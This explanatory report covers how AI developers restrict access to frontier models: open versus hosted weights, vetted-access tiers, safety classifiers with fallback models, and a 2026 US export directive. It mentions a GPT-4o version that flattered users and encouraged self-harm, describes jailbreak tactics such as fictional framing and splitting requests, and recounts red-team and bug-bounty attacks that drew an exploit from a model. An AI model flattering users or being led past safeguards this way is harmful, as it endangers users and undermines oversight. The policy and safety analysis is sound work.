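# Public access to the most capable language models and its effect on misuse and responsible use

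## What does public access to a powerful language model mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Public access to a model means that people outside the organisation that trained it can use it. The degree of access varies. A company can keep a model for its own staff, share it with a few partners, sell it, open it to anyone who makes an account, or publish the model itself for anyone to copy.

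The choice of how widely to share a model matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They can write working software, explain laboratory methods and draft persuasive letters, abilities that criminals can also use. Companies have mostly made this choice themselves. Researchers, governments and the companies disagree about whether wider sharing leads to more harm and who should be responsible when harm occurs.

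### The weights and where they are

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of connected calculations. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-2, an early model described in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages. Developers now add further training, called fine-tuning, to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

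After training, everything a language model has learned is stored in a file, its weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal who has a copy.

With a hosted model, the file stays on computers that the developer controls or that a cloud company runs for it. A person types a question into an app, or a customer's software sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program make requests of another. The model runs on the host's computers, and the answer comes back. The host can keep a record, block the request, close the account or replace the model with a different version.

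Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine or a rented one, so nothing they type has to pass through the developer's computers. They can also switch off any filter that came with the model and fine-tune it further to remove its refusals.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases that show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*, so OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million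 times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

People who want to misuse an open-weight model still face some obstacles. If Hugging Face takes a model down, many casual wrongdoers will not look for another copy, and the largest models need more computing power than a home computer has. Licence terms are a weaker obstacle. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

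Calling these models "open source", as people often do, usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with what a programmer needs to rebuild it, but most developers of open-weight models do not release their training data, and often withhold much of their code.

### The people involved and a few terms

Suppose a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website. The company that trained the model and first released it is the developer. The agency is the deployer, because it uses the model to provide a service, and the customer who asks the chatbot a question is the user. One organisation can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, developed the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the service.

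Misuse means using a model to cause harm or break the law, such as having a chatbot write emails in a bank's name to collect passwords. If a travel agency's chatbot invents a refund policy and a customer loses money, that harm is not misuse because it comes from the model's own error.

A capability is dual-use when it can serve both harmful and protective ends. Software that finds a security flaw in an online shop's payment page helps the owner fix it, but also helps a thief steal card numbers. Rules about access are hard to write because the owner and the thief may type the same request.

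A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as closing the account of the person behind the bank emails. One common kind is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Like a spam filter, it misses some bad messages and blocks some innocent ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a model refuses to explain how to break into a car, for instance, the user might ask for a scene from a novel in which an old thief teaches his apprentice how to do it. Jailbreaking has become harder, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps still works some of the time.

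### Five degrees of access

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access and argued against treating release as a choice between open and closed. Other schemes divide the range differently. The differences that matter for misuse are who can see what people do with a model, who can stop them, and whether the developer can withdraw the release.

| Who can use the model | Who can see the use | Who can stop it | Can the developer undo the release? |
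|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | There is no release to undo |
| Vetted partners | The developer, and each partner for its own staff | The developer, by ending a partner's access | Yes, if it kept the weights |
| Paying customers | The developer, and a deployer for its own users | The developer, or the deployer for its own users | Yes, though customers lose what they built on the model |
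| Everyone with an account | The developer | The developer, though a banned person may open a new account | Yes |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | No |

A company has the most control over a model that it uses only internally, but outsiders learn the least about it. Solaiman gives the example of Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced but did not let outsiders try. Other researchers can judge such a model only by what its developer publishes, and the developer can select the best samples.

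Giving a few partners access lets outsiders examine the model while keeping the group small enough for the developer to know everyone in it. Selling access through an API makes the group much larger, but the developer can still check customers' identities, limit how many requests they send and look for suspicious patterns. These checks are harder when a deployer sits between the developer and the users. For example, the developer may see requests from a travel agency without knowing which of the agency's customers typed them.

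Once anyone with an email address can open an account, the developer has far more users and knows less about each one. It can record their conversations, but no staff could read them all, so it relies on classifiers and other automated checks. The "yes" in the last column holds only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

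A developer can try to restrict downloads by sending the weights only to vetted researchers. Solaiman thought this was an unreliable technical barrier because a recipient can pass the file on, though it does create some obstacle. Unlike the other kinds of access in the table, a download can't be revoked, whereas a developer that lets too many people use a hosted model can remove some of them the next day.

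### From GPT-2 to a billion users

The argument about access to language models began in earnest on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). It published a much smaller version, with 117 million weights, and called the decision an experiment. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to gain time for discussion.

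In May 2019 OpenAI named its method "staged release". It would publish a family of models from small to large, pausing between releases so that people could study each model's effects. The public got a version with 345 million weights, while partners working on AI and security got the two larger ones. In November, nine months after announcing the model, OpenAI published the full model's weights.

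When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had some evidence about the risks. A Cornell University survey asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Outside these studies, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

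That finding is hard to interpret. The caution may have worked, the fears may have been exaggerated, or GPT-2 may just not have been good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI said that it took a few tries to get a good sample and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company also could not monitor what people did with downloaded copies, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

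Large companies grew more guarded afterwards. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API and kept the weights private. Among the releases from 2018 to 2022 that Solaiman charted, the most powerful language models tended to be closed, and the fully open ones came mainly from groups founded on a principle of openness, such as the volunteer collective EleutherAI.

ChatGPT greatly expanded public access to language models. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 as its first consumer product, and anyone in a supported country could sign up for free, without vetting. The company kept the weights on its own servers, which firmly limited what users could do to the model. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, counted 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025.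 By then, most people with an internet connection could use a model close to the best on the market. This trend towards openness partly reversed in April 2026, when developers again restricted the release of some of the strongest models.

Use of the ordinary products kept growing. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users in July 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users as of 29 September. The number of people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains that a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted accounts, and browser cookies for visitors who had not logged in, so a person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice. It is unclear whether the company still counts this way.

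Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) separately estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI products in general in the first quarter of the year, including 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. With a little over five billion people of working age, the global share is more than 900 million people. Most adults were not yet using these tools, even though access was nearly universal.

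### Two opposed intuitions

Giving more people access to a model raises the chance of harm, as Solaiman also reasons. Suppose that one user in a million wants to do serious harm, though nobody knows the real rate. Then 1.2 billion users would include 1,200 such people, and twice as many users would include 2,400. A company that admits only a few hundred vetted organisations will probably admit very few criminals.

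The arithmetic assumes that the next billion users will resemble the last. They may not, since people with a strong motive to misuse a tool may be among the first to try it. It also counts people without measuring what they achieve. Would-be fraudsters who already have a good tool may gain little from a second one, and safeguards will stop some of the others.

The intuition in favor of broad access is that narrow access gives insiders both the benefits and the power to decide how the technology develops and whose values it reflects. Broad access lets a small firm or a poorly funded university use tools it could never have built. It also helps society learn what the tools do. For example, people outside OpenAI found the fault in GPT-4o in April 2025, after its release. OpenAI could act on the discovery because it still held the weights and the harm was of a kind that a company can stop once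 it knows about it. Learning from experience is a much worse approach if the first serious harm is an epidemic.

Public access may also help with defence. People who know what AI-written fraud looks like may be harder to fool, and programmers with a strong model can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped to foil an attempt to exploit one. But a company can run such a tool without opening it to the public, so this example supports giving AI to defenders more than giving it to everyone. Some hope that societies will adapt more broadly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence about which protective measures work.

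*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping other models closed might hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power. On that view, the right degree of access depends on what a particular model can do, and a developer that plans to publish the weights has to find that out before the release.

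## How do AI companies decide who may use their strongest models?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. It gave the model to organisations that build or protect widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A criminal could have used the same findings to break into computer systems.

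Companies have three main ways to release their strongest models. In a staged release, they give access to a few users first and more later. With trusted access, they admit people who pass a check of their identity and purpose. They can also release the model to everyone, with safeguards that block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic and OpenAI now combine all three. Much of what outsiders know about the details comes from the companies' own announcements and help pages.

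### A head start for defenders

Anthropic called its staged release Project Glasswing. It expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to have equally capable models before long, and it wanted the maintainers of important software to find and fix flaws first. It gave access to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, pointed out on the day of the announcement that Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model. Restricting access because of its security capabilities therefore also meant that people who wanted it for law or chemistry had to wait.

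Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. The count is the company's own, and finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed. By then Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

Anthropic released a public version a week later, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic started with the full model and then expanded access, but the public never got quite what the partners had.

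### Checking the user

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI set out a different approach. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that the danger of a hacking capability depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI preferred to set objective criteria, check identities and automate the process over time, because it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had begun in February, and OpenAI now planned to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

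What people received depended on how much they could prove. Everyone OpenAI approved got its existing models with fewer refusals on security questions. Customers in the highest tiers could also get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less. The model could also examine a finished program for flaws or malicious code without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. At first, OpenAI gave it only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. So in the highest tiers OpenAI, too, was deciding centrally who could use which tools to defend themselves.

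Two days later the company applied a stricter version of trusted access to biology. GPT-Rosalind is a model for research in biology and drug discovery, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) offered it only to qualified business customers in the United States. Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, an applicant had to show three things:

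- It does legitimate research with a clear public benefit.
- It has rules against misuse by its own staff, a way to report misconduct, and a named person who answers for safety.
- It gives the model only to employees with a defined need, and removes their access promptly when the need ends.

The person filling in the form also had to show a government identity document. This process vets institutions, so a gifted amateur with good intentions could not pass it.

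Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that more than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use to train AI systems. Vetting OpenAI's customers does not address that concern, because another developer could train a model on the same data and offer it without vetting its users.

### One model in two versions

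On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. The two differ in their safeguards, which Anthropic can lift in one area and keep in another. Glasswing partners got the model without the security safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would keep the security safeguards and drop the biology ones.

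Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to write a program that breaks into a web server. Safety classifiers check the request and the model's output. If they flag either one, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is notified. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, so the safety of the arrangement depends on the weaker model's limits. A user whose harmless request is flagged gets a weaker answer, which is still much better than a refusal.

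The classifiers cover security, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varies by user. Someone who uses Fable 5 to plan holidays may never see a fallback, but a biologist at launch would have seen one for almost every question about their work, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology questions.

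Security requests were harder to sort, since Anthropic wanted programmers to be able to fix their own software. Anthropic divides them into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test its defences | Block |
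| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow, with some mistakes |

Professionals do the work in the second row every day. The client's permission makes it legitimate, but a classifier that reads only the request cannot confirm that the client gave permission. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for the public and directs professionals to trusted access.

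The blocked part of the third row is most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to stop some probably harmless requests, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the margin for this model was much larger than for any earlier one. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only the harmless requests in the margin.

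Before the launch, Anthropic had outsiders attack these safeguards. A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. That test is fairly easy to pass, because it leaves out attackers who spread a task over many messages. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

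### What a strict classifier costs

A classifier that catches more harmful requests may also block more innocent ones. In a hypothetical example, people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are innocent. A strict classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the innocent ones would miss 10 harmful requests and block 49,950 innocent ones. A lenient classifier that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 1% would miss 100 harmful requests and block 9,990 innocent ones.

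Switching from the lenient classifier to the strict one stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more innocent ones, or 444 for each additional harmful request stopped. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that about 98% of the requests the strict classifier blocks are innocent, compared with about 92% for the lenient one.

A trade-off of 444 to one would be poor for preventing a single scam email, which the sender could write without help, but excellent for preventing a step towards an epidemic. Anthropic reasoned similarly about biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it says that it accepted many wrongly blocked questions because misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

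The sums treat each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker who is blocked will rephrase and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The main argument for keeping records is that a company can prevent this only if it notices the failed attempts that come before a success.

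With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic, including business customers' traffic. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records help Anthropic find attacks spread over many requests. The policy also puts off customers with secrets to protect, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that it has a real commercial cost.

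A developer can shift the balance between the two kinds of error by moving the line, or reduce both by building a better classifier. In our example, a better classifier might miss only 10 harmful requests while blocking only 9,990 innocent ones. Anthropic has done some of each. In late June it trained a new security classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often. In August it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecule design still don't, so Fable 5 remains of little use to professional drug developers. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, a much less precise claim than the 85%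 figure.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

If some jailbreaks will always get through, companies and governments need a way to tell a nuisance from an emergency. They had no agreed way in June 2026, when a report of a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Fable 5 three days after its launch and Anthropic to withdraw it until 1 July. Anthropic then drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

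- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Help that speeds up an expert scores highest.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same trick works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the trick into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the trick. One that is already public gets the full score.

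The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

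Comparing a jailbroken model with competitors' models makes sense if the aim is to measure what an attacker gains. It also means that a jailbreak is rated less serious whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even though the attacker can do just as much damage. If every developer measures itself against the others, all their models can become more dangerous while each developer reports only a small gain for attackers.

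The baseline was also central to the June dispute. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same, and concluded that the jailbreak had exposed nothing special. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a less favourable account, in which researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks, and Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem. Anthropic's large stake in the answer is a good reason for someone else to make the assessment.

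Outsiders can report jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through a new programme. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the programme unusually transparent because anyone can take part without signing a secrecy agreement and can later publish what they found. But the programme pays nothing and covers only security. Most other AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes.

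### The gates in autumn 2026

Anthropic gradually replaced its list of chosen partners with an application process. In August it put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that looks for flaws in a customer's code. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that customers receive only certain results, such as a description of the flaw or a proposed repair, and that the product rejects requests to carry out an attack. Customers get much of the model's benefit without being able to direct it freely.

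In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers. By then OpenAI had renamed its own programme Daybreak and split it into Blue and Red. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with OpenAI's for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company asks for | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Help with analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming flaws |
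| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Also evidence of real testing work, such as professional certificates or past reports | Help with authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Also an in-depth review with the US government | Help with testing systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Verification and details of the intended use | Fewer refusals on some models |
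| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation and its planned work | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Companies restrict access for biology work in similar ways. GPT-Rosalind became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. The Research tier includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires separate approval. University labs in the United States can now apply through an academic plan. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for its own models.

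On 9 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) repeated the June design, in which one model is offered as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to those who pass verification. The contrast that Axios drew in April has since faded and in one respect reversed. An independent researcher can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. The same researcher can get Daybreak Blue from OpenAI, but OpenAI's strongest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards there. Only Daybreak Red reduces that model's refusals, and individuals cannot apply for it.

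### Weak points

On the day Anthropic opened restricted access to Mythos Preview, a small group in a private chat channel got into the model by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information leaked from Mercor, an AI training company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story came out two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

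Both companies now ask for stronger security. Individuals in Daybreak must register at least one physical security key, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to do so. A thief cannot copy such a key as they could a password, though users may also keep other ways of signing in, such as a digital credential stored on a phone. Anthropic requires organisations in its two upper tiers to run background checks on staff and use devices that the organisation controls. The organisations attest to these measures themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their word. A physical key also doesn't stop an employee who has one from misusing their access.

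Records would help to catch that employee, but Anthropic has loosened its rules on keeping them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still gives 30-day retention as the default, though some verified security customers who were already exempt can keep their exemption. Anthropic is building a system that would monitor such customers automatically while the data stays on infrastructure they control. Until it is ready, Anthropic will hold the fewest records on some of the customers who use the version with the fewest safeguards.

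Vetting also depends on the company's judgement, even where the criteria are public. Anthropic lists in detail the evidence it wants and gives small testing firms a way to qualify without famous credentials, but it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's decision rests partly on whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a less objective test than the one it promised in April. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Automated checks can also fail. OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue users after finding a fault in its own verification process, then apologised and told them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

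Rejected applicants can still use the public models, and Anthropic lets them apply again after seven days. These options help a hobbyist more than they help a security firm whose competitor was accepted.

Commercial interests may also influence who gets access. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public helps advertise it, and outsiders could not easily check that claim in June, when *Behold Mythos!*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, noted that no independent evaluations of Mythos 5 were available yet. Anthropic's stated reason for the distillation classifier is to protect the public from copies without safeguards, but the classifier also protects the company from competitors. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the market research firm Forrester, warns that Mythos requires "a hefty wallet" as well as approval, and so widens the gap between rich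 and poor defenders.

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps that make access fairer to people with little money. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees admission to Daybreak. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview and cut the price again in November. In August, it also announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. These steps do not let anyone outside the companies check who has been kept out, or why.

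## When can a government stop or delay a public release?

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves when to release a model. That month, the federal government held back the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. No act of Congress sets a procedure for approving language models. The government relied instead on an export law and on the companies' willingness to comply with its requests.

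This reversed the policy President Trump set in January 2025, when he rescinded a Biden-era order within hours of returning to office. The order had made frontier developers share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads the president's council of technology and science advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened people but conceded "there was some truth to it", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

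### A voluntary review

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a review that AI developers could join voluntarily. The review works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
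2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can protect systems such as power grids and banks.

The order's period of up to 30 days ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a review before the public release. The public may have to wait longer. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would fall outside the definition. The order also gives the government no power to block a model that does badly in the tests, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

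The length of the review was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The case for a review is that the newest models can find unknown software flaws and write working exploits with little human help, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order (2026). If officials learn what a model can do before criminals have it, they can repair government systems and warn the companies that run hospitals and water supplies. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. A month is enough time to find many flaws, but fixing them often takes longer.

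### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order, before any agency had finished designing the review. Officials asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily and Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that immediately required it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone.

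A rule about foreigners had this effect because Anthropic did not know which users were foreign. A chatbot company has a customer's email address, perhaps a payment card, and an internet address that suggests a country, but none of these establishes citizenship. A French student in Boston, for example, looks the same to the company as her American room-mate. Business customers' users are even harder to identify, because the requests come from the customer's software and not from a named employee. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect at once. With a few weeks' notice it could have asked people for passports, though many would probably have refused.

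### Why giving access counted as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides what needs a licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". For example, if an American engineer in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China because the colleague could take the knowledge home.

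BIS usually controls a technology by publishing a rule that applies to every company. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Public restrictions often follow. The letters are fast, partly because fewer people have to agree to them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that they do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves (S&P Global, 2026).

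The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick cited two powers in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under the other, BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

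To apply these powers to a chatbot, the department had to stretch the law in two ways. It treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas a January 2025 rule had covered only model weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as a "release" of that technology to the user.

Treating remote use as a release is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice to companies. Someone who uses a hosted model receives answers but not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software on someone else's computer is not an export if the user gets neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown infers from this that BIS did not already have that power. That inference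 is fair but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The government's best reply is probably that a model's answers can be dangerous. A working exploit for a bank's software is sensitive technical information whether it comes in a file or from a chatbot. Mayer Brown mentions a similar, narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with what these particular models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

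Even that reading does not explain why the letter applied to so many countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using those provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards. If that leaves the court with nothing to decide, officials could use the same legal theory on the next model even though no judge has examined that theory.

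### What did the Amazon report show?

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Its concern came from the Amazon researchers' report on the software flaws and one exploit they had obtained from Fable 5. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, so it had little obvious reason to want the model banned.

Lutnick's letter contained no details of the danger. Anthropic said on the day the letter arrived that officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers make that request every day. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models reproduced the findings, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest models, could produce the exploit. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no developer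 could release anything, because every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks.

Some outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not what the same technique would have achieved against difficult targets, where Fable 5's advantage over a small model would matter most. Finding that out would require trying the technique on well-defended software with different models and comparing the results. The government may have done this. Kessler told Congress in July that it makes "its own independent assessments" of frontier models. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report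 that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, and insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

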